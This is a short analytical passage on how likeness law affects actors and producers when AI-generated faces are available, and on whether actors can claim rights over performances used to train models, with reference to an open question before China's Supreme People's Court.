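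Stricter likeness law could make performers like Fang more attractive to producers. A producer who can no longer use a star's face for free can hire an actor, license a face or generate one that belongs to nobody. A generated face requires no licence fee, and nobody can veto its use. Better enforcement protects stars from copying and may create a small market in extras' faces, but it doesn't give producers a reason to film real people.

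Actors can claim a likeness right in the pauses and gestures that a model learned from thousands of performances only if viewers recognise a particular person in the result. The Supreme People's Court left open whether companies may train models on copyrighted works without permission. Even if it rules that they need permission, the copyright in a film normally belongs to its producer, so the actors would be paid only if their contracts or a new law required it.
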